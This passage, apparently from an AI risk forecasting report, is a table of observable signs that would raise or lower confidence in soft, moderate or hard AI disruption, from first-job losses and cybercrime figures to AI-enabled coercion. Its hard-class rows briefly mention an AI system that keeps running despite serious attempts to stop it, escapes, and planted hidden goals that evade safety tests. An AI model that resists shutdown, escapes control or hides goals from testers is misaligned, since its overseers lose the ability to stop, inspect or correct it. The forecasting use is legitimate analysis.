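The signs below are events or measurements that outsiders could observe, at least if companies and governments allowed some inspection. Several rows use thresholds from the forecasts above. The dollar figures for cybercrime are the panel's median forecasts of losses reported to the FBI in 2028, one for slow AI progress and one for rapid progress. A sign in the third column for soft disruption suggests that the outcome will be more severe.

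| Class | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Young workers who missed out on first jobs catch up by their thirties | The employment gap follows them as they age |
| Soft | American cybercrime losses in 2028 are near $35 billion | Losses pass $50 billion, and insurers stop offering cover |
| Moderate | One AI-related event costs more than $100 billion and essential services take months to recover | AI spreads widely for years, and outages still end within days |
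| Moderate | A large democracy uses AI to suppress opposition and stops holding free elections | Voters and courts still remove leaders who rely heavily on AI |
| Moderate | A government changes an ally's policy by threatening to cut off its AI | Several countries supply models of similar quality |
| Hard | An AI system keeps running for months despite serious attempts to stop it | Developers stop escapes within hours, and outside inspectors confirm it |
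| Hard | Safety tests miss hidden goals that researchers planted in a model | Independent testers reliably find planted goals, even in the most capable models |
| Hard | Robots run mines, power stations and chip factories without human staff | Essential services regularly pass drills with their AI switched off |
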